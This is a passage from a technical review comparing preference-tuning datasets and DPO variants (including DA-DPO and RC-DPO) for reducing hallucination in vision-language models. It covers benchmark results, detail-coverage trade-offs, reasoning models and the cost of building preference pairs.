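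Amirloo and colleagues compared two models on all 96 questions and disagreed with 21 of the judge's scores. They found that scores from MMHal-Bench-V matched human judgments better.

The choice of judge changes the results of the 5,000-pair comparison:

| Training pairs | Text-only judge | Judge with the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| VLFeedback | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| POVID | 2.93 | 2.93 |
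| RLHF-V | 3.25 | 3.35 |

RLHF-V's pairs improved the score and ranked first whether the judge had only the text or also the image. The other two datasets improved the score only when the judge had the image.

Amirloo and colleagues also found that Object HalBench misses some invented objects. They report recall from it but not hallucination rates, so their results can't be compared directly with most results from other papers.

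### Do the results hold for newer models?

LLaVA 1.6 is an old model, and newer studies tend to compare losses on one dataset instead of comparing datasets. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, uses RLHF-V's data to compare DPO, mDPO and other losses on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also tests a new loss, using both RLHF-V and RLAIF-V data.

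Research on text-only models had a similar gap. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes a lack of systematic comparisons of DPO datasets under the same training setup, and compares five datasets this way. The datasets contain no images, so the paper doesn't show how human correction, AI ranking and editing compare for vision-language models.

The trade-off between hallucination and detail appears in newer models. *DA-DPO* (2026) introduces a version of DPO that accounts for each pair's difficulty, and tests it on Qwen2.5-VL 3B with 50,000 pairs from BPO. Before tuning, the model covered 68.0% of the annotated content in AMBER's images. Coverage fell to 62.5% with plain DPO and 57.6% with DA-DPO.

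DA-DPO reduced the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 30.7% to 25.0%. But scores dropped from 88.6 to 80.6 on POPE and from 62.5 to 56.4 on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. The paper's claim that general ability held up or improved is therefore overstated.

This loss doesn't always occur. When Long and colleagues tuned the larger Qwen2.5-VL 7B with plain DPO, the model's caption score, which combines accuracy and coverage, rose.

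### Reasoning models and RC-DPO

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer, and either part can contain a hallucination. *Reasoning Matters* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces reasoning-conditioned DPO (RC-DPO) and compares it with two existing methods on four 7-billion-parameter reasoning models. The table shows response-level hallucination rates on Object HalBench.

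| Model | Untuned | RLAIF-V | OPA-DPO | RC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7% | 38.0% | 40.0% | 21.7% |
| MM-Eureka | 34.0% | 33.3% | 29.0% | 21.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7% | 33.0% | 30.3% | 18.7% |
| OpenVLThinker | 31.7% | 27.3% | 27.0% | 24.3% |

RLAIF-V cut LLaVA 1.5's rate by 81%, but here it made two of the four models slightly worse. OPA-DPO's results are also uneven. The large gains on LLaVA 1.5 don't carry over automatically, though part of the reason may be that Kong and colleagues used only 5,000 examples for preference tuning, compared with RLAIF-V's original 16,000 prompts.

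They argue that ordinary DPO mainly improves the final answer and neglects the reasoning. As evidence, they trained a version of OPA-DPO in which the chosen and rejected responses had the same reasoning and only the answers differed. Its hallucination rate was close to that of normal OPA-DPO. They also found that final answers contained no invented objects when the reasoning contained none.

RC-DPO keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds a second comparison with the margin

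$$m_{\text{RC}} = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,c_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid x,c_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,c_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid x,c_l)}\right]$$

Here x is the image and prompt, a_w is the preferred answer, c_w is good reasoning and c_l is damaged reasoning. The answer is the same on both sides, so the policy has to make it more probable after the good reasoning than after the damaged reasoning, relative to the reference model.

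To get good reasoning, the model tries many sequences of steps, and Qwen3-VL, a newer vision-language model, scores the completed ones. To damage it, Kong and colleagues delete the 20% of words that draw most heavily on the image, as measured by the model's attention. For the dining table, "I see a bowl and a cup, but no fork" might become "I see a and a, but no fork". The policy then learns to make the answer "There is no fork" more probable after the intact sentence than after the damaged one.

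These deletions may introduce a shortcut, because the damaged text is often ungrammatical and the policy can recognise it without using the image. The standard DPO term in the loss also uses this text in its rejected responses, much as POVID's noisy-image stage uses broken phrases. Replacing the deleted words with plausible false ones would be a harder test.

RC-DPO nevertheless reduced every model's hallucination on Object HalBench. On MMHal-Bench, it also lowered MM-Eureka's hallucination rate from 54.2% to 40.6% and ThinkLite-VL's from 68.8% to 43.8%.

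The answers again became less complete. Coverage on AMBER fell from 63.7% to 59.5% for R1-Onevision, from 59.3% to 56.2% for MM-Eureka, and from 58.3% to 56.8% for ThinkLite-VL. MM-Eureka's scores on MME perception and on VMCBench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, rose slightly, so it showed no sign of a broader loss of ability.

Kong and colleagues compare training methods using only RLAIF-V's data, so their results don't show whether corrected, ranked or edited pairs work best for reasoning models. The *Ovis2.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes other sources of pairs for that vision-language model. Its developers checked answers to reasoning tasks against known solutions and used another model's scores for general tasks. Checking against known solutions avoids relying on a fallible judge, but it works only for questions with a definite answer.

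### What the methods cost

Equal numbers of pairs don't cost the same. The table uses published figures to estimate the cost of 1,000 pairs.

| Source of pairs | Published figure | Per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons (LLaVA-RLHF) | $3,000 for 10,000 pairs | $300 |
| GPT-4V's corrections, as estimated in the HSA-DPO paper | $1,600 for 16,000 pairs | $100 |
| Trained detector and rewriter (HSA-DPO) | $600 for 16,000 pairs | $38 |
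| GPT-4V's ratings (VLFeedback) | about $330 for 399,400 pairs | $0.83 |
| Open judge (RLAIF-V, 7B model) | 384 GPU-hours for at most 32,000 pairs | at least 12 GPU-hours |

At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, RLAIF-V's pairs would cost at least $24 per thousand. VLFeedback's figure leaves out the cost of generating the answers. Human correction probably costs more than comparison.

Training compute also varies widely. RLHF-V took less than 8 GPU-hours on A100s and the 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model took 48, while Li and colleagues report up to 480 for a single run with VLFeedback. RC-DPO took about 22 GPU-hours, not counting the search for good reasoning, but it used L20s, a different type of GPU.

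For the price of 5,000 human comparisons ($1,500), a developer could have GPT-4V rate the answers to about 375,000 prompts. Comparing the methods on equal budgets instead of equal numbers of pairs would therefore give VLFeedback far more data. The extra data would probably help it on LLaVA-Bench, but going from 5,000 pairs to the full dataset did not improve its MMHal-Bench-V score.
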